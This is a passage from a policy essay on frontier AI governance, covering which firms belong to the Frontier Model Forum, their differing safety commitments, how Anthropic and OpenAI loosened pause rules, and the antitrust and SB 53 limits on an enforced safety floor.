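The six member firms listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* don't include xAI, Nvidia, Mistral or the Chinese companies that publish some of the strongest downloadable models. Even if all six met a strict floor, an attacker could try other models. FAR.AI makes the same point about its own results, noting that someone refused by one model can take the request to another.

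The members also make different commitments outside the Forum. Five of them signed the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but Meta refused. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the White House accord, but Amazon and Microsoft did not. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, in which companies promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

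李 reports that Meta and many open-model developers will probably be outside SAFA's first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. Critics worry that those developers will have little say in the rules. A former participant in the Forum's work doubted that such bodies solve the underlying problem, and suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating a new institution.

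Mistral and Cohere promised to follow common standards when they signed the Paris call, but neither belongs to the Forum or had a vote on its guidance. Some companies that did have a vote haven't made that promise.

### Whether members can lower their own rules

A floor is only useful if a firm can't lower it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

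OpenAI had already made a related change in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Both firms have an understandable reason. If Anthropic paused alone, a less careful company might end up with the most capable model. But rules that depend on what competitors do can weaken one another. If one firm relaxes its safeguards, a second firm has a reason to relax its own, and the first can then cite the second as justification.

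An enforced floor is the usual solution. If all the leading firms had to pause at the same point, none would fall behind the others by pausing. The Forum seems like a natural place to agree on such a floor. Yet Anthropic's change didn't conflict with any of the Forum's requirements, because the membership conditions cover delaying a deployment but not pausing development.

Antitrust law may explain why the Forum hasn't tried. Competitors who agree to slow down their products risk breaking it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked in September 2026 for a narrow waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards, and Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

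A 2004 US act lets organizations that develop standards limit the damages they might owe in an antitrust case if they notify the government and use an open, balanced process with a right of appeal. The protection covers work on standards and probably wouldn't extend to an agreement to pause. For the rest of its guidance, the Forum would gain legal protection from the same openness that would make its documents standards.

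SB 53 also makes it harder for a firm to weaken its framework quietly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and explain why it made the change. A firm can still weaken its framework, and California can then hold it only to the weaker version.
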